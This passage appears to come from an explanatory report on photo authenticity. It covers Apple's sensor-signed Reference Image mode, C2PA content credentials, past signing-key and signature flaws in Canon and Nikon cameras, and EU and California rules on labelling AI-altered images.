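### Apple Reference Image

In a press release on 9 September, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that signs the sensor readings before processing them. In a technical post six days later, Apple (2026) argued that signing only after processing lets an attacker feed false pixels into the sensor connection or alter the picture through a compromised operating system.

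The post and a German summary, Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, describe these steps:

1. The user enables the feature in the settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor then starts up in a special capture mode.
2. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. A separate security processor signs values that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length.
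3. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's servers, one from before the photo and one from after it.
4. It stores all this as a "digital negative" next to the ordinary photo.
5. If the user wants a viewable reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, and a neural network rates whether the data have the physical properties of real sensor readings.
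6. The servers demosaic the image, adjust its tones and compress it as a JPEG, which Apple signs.

The timestamps show only the period in which a photo was taken. If the phone obtained one timestamp at 14:00 and the next at 14:10, the photo was taken between those times. Phones request a timestamp every 15 minutes on average, but the gap is much longer when a phone has no connection.

In the Photos app, the user can view the reference image next to the ordinary one. This comparison is the most useful part of the system for detecting hidden content alteration. If the ordinary photo shows a patterned window and the reference image shows a plain one, the phone's later processing probably added the pattern. According to 9to5Mac, users can also share the signatures with the picture. Rechsteiner notes that viewing a reference image requires version 27 of Apple's operating systems.

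The sixth step could still introduce errors, because demosaicing always relies on a prior. RedShark News' *Apple RAW 9 brings machine learning denoising to Core Image* reports that Apple's new general software for raw files removes noise with machine learning at this stage. If the servers did the same, the reference image could contain small invented details. Outsiders should be able to find out, because Apple promises, in a passage quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives. Rechsteiner expects the pictures to look less brilliant than ordinary iPhone photos, which would fit a process with little enhancement.

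After development, the negative moves to the folder for deleted photos, and the phone erases it 30 days later unless the user saves it. After that, the signed JPEG remains, but nobody can develop the sensor data again with different software, so a later dispute may be harder to settle.

The neural network in the fifth step only assesses the data, so it can't add detail. It could in principle reject an unusual but genuine photograph. Apple can also revoke individual images, or all images from one sensor, if it discovers a forgery.

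### Where a signed negative does not help

Users have to turn on Reference mode before they take the picture. This suits a photojournalist who expects someone to question the photo, but most people who discover an altered detail had no reason to anticipate a dispute when they took theirs.

The mode also works only with the main camera, whereas the moon pictures and 100x zooms described earlier depended on long lenses. If Apple's competitors copied the feature with the same restriction, it would not cover the photographs most likely to contain invented detail.

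At launch, Apple did not offer the mode in China, citing regulatory requirements. iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could not capture reference images, although people there with the new operating systems could develop and view them.

A reference image doesn't prove that the scene was real. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that someone could photograph a screen. The sensor would record the screen faithfully and sign the result. The test with a blurred moon on a monitor is a harmless example. A correct reference image would show the blur, revealing that any craters in the ordinary photo had been added, but its signature would not reveal that the moon was on a monitor.

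The same developers questioned whether anonymity should depend on Apple's cloud. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's stated requirement is that an outside observer can't tell whether two images share a device. Both accounts could be partly right, since Apple must be able to link a sensor's images in order to revoke them all.

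The strongest case for the feature is that it could help defend real pictures that people dismiss as fake. Sam Gregory's human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for verifiable photos and video about fifteen years ago, partly because people claimed that genuine footage from Syria was false. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) welcomes Apple's move but raises unanswered questions. A signed negative could also help a photographer whose picture looks edited because a neural codec changed it, or whose picture a detector wrongly labelled as synthetic.

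Discussion since the release has focused more on Apple's published design than on tests of actual phones. A tester could start by photographing a sheet of random digits in Reference mode from increasing distances. Digits too small for the sensor to resolve should blur in the reference image, and any sharp but wrong digit would point to a fault in the development step.

### Content credentials on Pixels and dedicated cameras

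Most other manufacturers that sign photographs use content credentials, which are signed metadata that follow the standard of an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The metadata contain statements about the picture, such as which device made it, and a hash that ties these statements to the pixels. A program that edits the picture can add a new signed record that refers to the previous one.

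Leica, Sony and Nikon have adopted the standard, according to Rechsteiner. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* announces that the phone's own camera app adds content credentials to the photos it creates. The phone produces these credentials without a server, and Google Photos displays them.

Apple objects that such systems attach the record after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. For hidden alteration, this is a fair criticism of a phone that signs finished pictures, because the signature also covers the enhancement. But the stage at which a manufacturer signs the picture matters more here than the metadata format.

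Apple also warns that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity. Whether it does depends on the implementation. Google designed the Pixel 10 to use a different signing key for each picture, so that outsiders can't use the keys to link a photographer's images to one another.

Google's label for generated zoom detail, "edited with AI tools", is better than no label, but the same words could describe a photo in which software removed a tourist from a beach. The label doesn't show which part of the picture changed or how little the sensor recorded there, so Google's promise that the metadata will document an image's "full journey" is overstated.

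If a manufacturer treats a moon enhancer as part of ordinary capture and does not label it as AI, the photo's credentials can give the correct camera and time while the viewer remains unaware that craters were added.

### Broken signatures and missing metadata

Anyone who steals a camera's signing key can use it to sign any picture. In 2010 the software company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to make altered pictures that Canon's own verification software accepted as original.

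In 2025, a photographer found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture from elsewhere with a new exposure and sign the result as genuine. This didn't require a stolen key, because the camera itself correctly calculated a signature for content it hadn't recorded. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates.

A more common problem is that the credentials disappear. Many websites discard metadata when they resize an upload, and screenshots lose it too. The recipient then has an unsigned picture and can't tell from the missing credentials whether it was altered, because nearly all genuine photographs are unsigned too.

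If a service compresses a picture again but keeps its metadata, the old hash no longer matches, because even a harmless JPEG step changes some pixels. The service can sign the new version, but if it used a neural codec, the new signature would also certify any digit that the codec changed. The old hash can show that the file has changed, but not which details differ.

An invisible watermark can survive some changes that remove metadata. Apple plans to add SynthID to most edited images in an update in late 2026. Gizmodo's *Apple Launches Feature to Prove iPhone 18 Photos Are Not AI Generated* describes SynthID as a Google DeepMind tool that hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content, and reports that OpenAI also uses it for images. Finding the signal is good evidence that a participating tool made or edited the picture, but a picture with no detectable signal could still have come from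 a phone with a moon mode, a neural codec or any other tool that doesn't add the watermark.

### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

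The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026. The transition matters for features such as the Pixel 10's zoom, which Google released in 2025, but not for systems that first reached the market after August 2026.

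The Commission also organised a voluntary code of practice for marking AI content. The first draft, published in December 2025, recommended combining methods such as signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single method is reliable enough. The code helps manufacturers decide how to mark a picture, but the Act's exceptions determine whether a camera feature needs a mark at all.

A generative zoom at 100x seems to fall under the duty, at least when it replaces unreadable print with new shapes. A manufacturer could argue that digital zoom is standard editing, which would be reasonable at 35x in good light. The same feature may therefore be exempt for one photograph but not another.

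Automatic moon enhancement is harder to classify. Sharpening craters on the real moon arguably leaves the picture's meaning unchanged, but putting a lunar surface on the eclipsed sun clearly changes it, so the exception no longer applies. Software that has misidentified the sun as the moon can't detect this, and the manufacturer has to design the marking before it knows which kind of picture a customer will take.

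A neural codec raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Its purpose is to reproduce the input, so a developer would probably claim the exception. At higher quality, the exception would apply to most pictures, but not to those with a miscompression. A strict reading of "to the extent" could require a mark on those images alone. Identifying them would require a check at encoding time like the one described in the previous section.

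The Xerox fault would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and the scanner compared symbols using a fixed threshold.

A separate duty requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. This can't help with alterations the publisher doesn't know about. If a messaging app's compression removes the cross from a church in a photograph, a newspaper that receives the photograph can't disclose the change unless someone notices it.

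### California's rules for cameras and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, covers devices that record photographs, video or sound, including cameras and phones, if the manufacturer first produces them for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. To the extent technically feasible, these devices must embed hidden disclosures in captured content by default and give the user an option to include them.

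The law requires the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date of creation or alteration. This information would help establish where a picture came from. But the law does not require a list of enhancements or an unprocessed copy, so a phone could comply without warning its owner that it had added craters or a false window pattern.

From 2 August 2026, other parts of the law apply to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images that their systems create, and offer users a visible label for images that the systems create or alter. Google's zoom model might qualify. It is arguable whether the model "creates" a photograph or only alters one, and the hidden disclosure may be compulsory only if it creates one.

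Under the law's definition, generative AI must produce output that imitates the structure and characteristics of its training data. A neural decoder arguably does this when it fills in missing detail, but the law is aimed mainly at image generators, and calling every decompressed photograph AI-created would be an odd reading of it. That reading would also require codec makers to label pictures that are usually accurate.

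From 1 January 2027, California also forbids large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard-compliant provenance data, as far as technically feasible. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of content credentials, but it doesn't prevent the platform's own compression from changing the picture. A digit in a photo could still be altered while the provenance data stays intact.

### When every photograph has an AI label

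The main objection to labels is that a rule requiring them can cover too many images or too few. Trained networks now reduce noise in many ordinary photographs, so a rule that covers every use of AI would put the same label on nearly all of them. A rule that exempts ordinary processing would leave out moon modes and neural codecs.

Suppose a service handles a million photos, all processed by some trained network, and 1,000 of them have a detail with a changed meaning. In this invented example, 400 of the 1,000 are among 10,000 pictures made with generative zoom:

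| Rule | Photos with a label | Share of labelled photos with a changed detail | Changed photos without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every use of a trained network | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Label generative zoom only | 10,000 | 4% | 600 |
| Exempt all automatic processing | 0 | – | 1,000 |

Under the first rule, a label doesn't help viewers decide which pictures to check. Under the second, a labelled photo is 40 times as likely to be wrong as the average photo, but most errors are in unlabelled photos, which the rule encourages people to trust.

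The second rule is still better than the other two, and manufacturers could make its labels more informative. A phone can't detect whether it has changed a word, but it can record how far it enlarged each area and where it ran an enhancement model. A label such as "Enlarged 20 times, detail added by software" would give viewers a reason to distrust small print. It would be equally useful whether the software used a diffusion model or an older network.

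An early signed copy avoids much of the argument over definitions, because viewers can compare it with the final picture and the manufacturer doesn't have to decide which processing counts as AI. The copy takes up storage and can't recover detail that the sensor never resolved, but it can show that the detail was missing from the start. For compressed pictures, Hofer and Böhme's idea of fetching a larger version on demand would serve the same purpose.

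Neither the EU's marking duty nor California's camera rules require such a copy. Apple and Google provide one voluntarily in certain modes.
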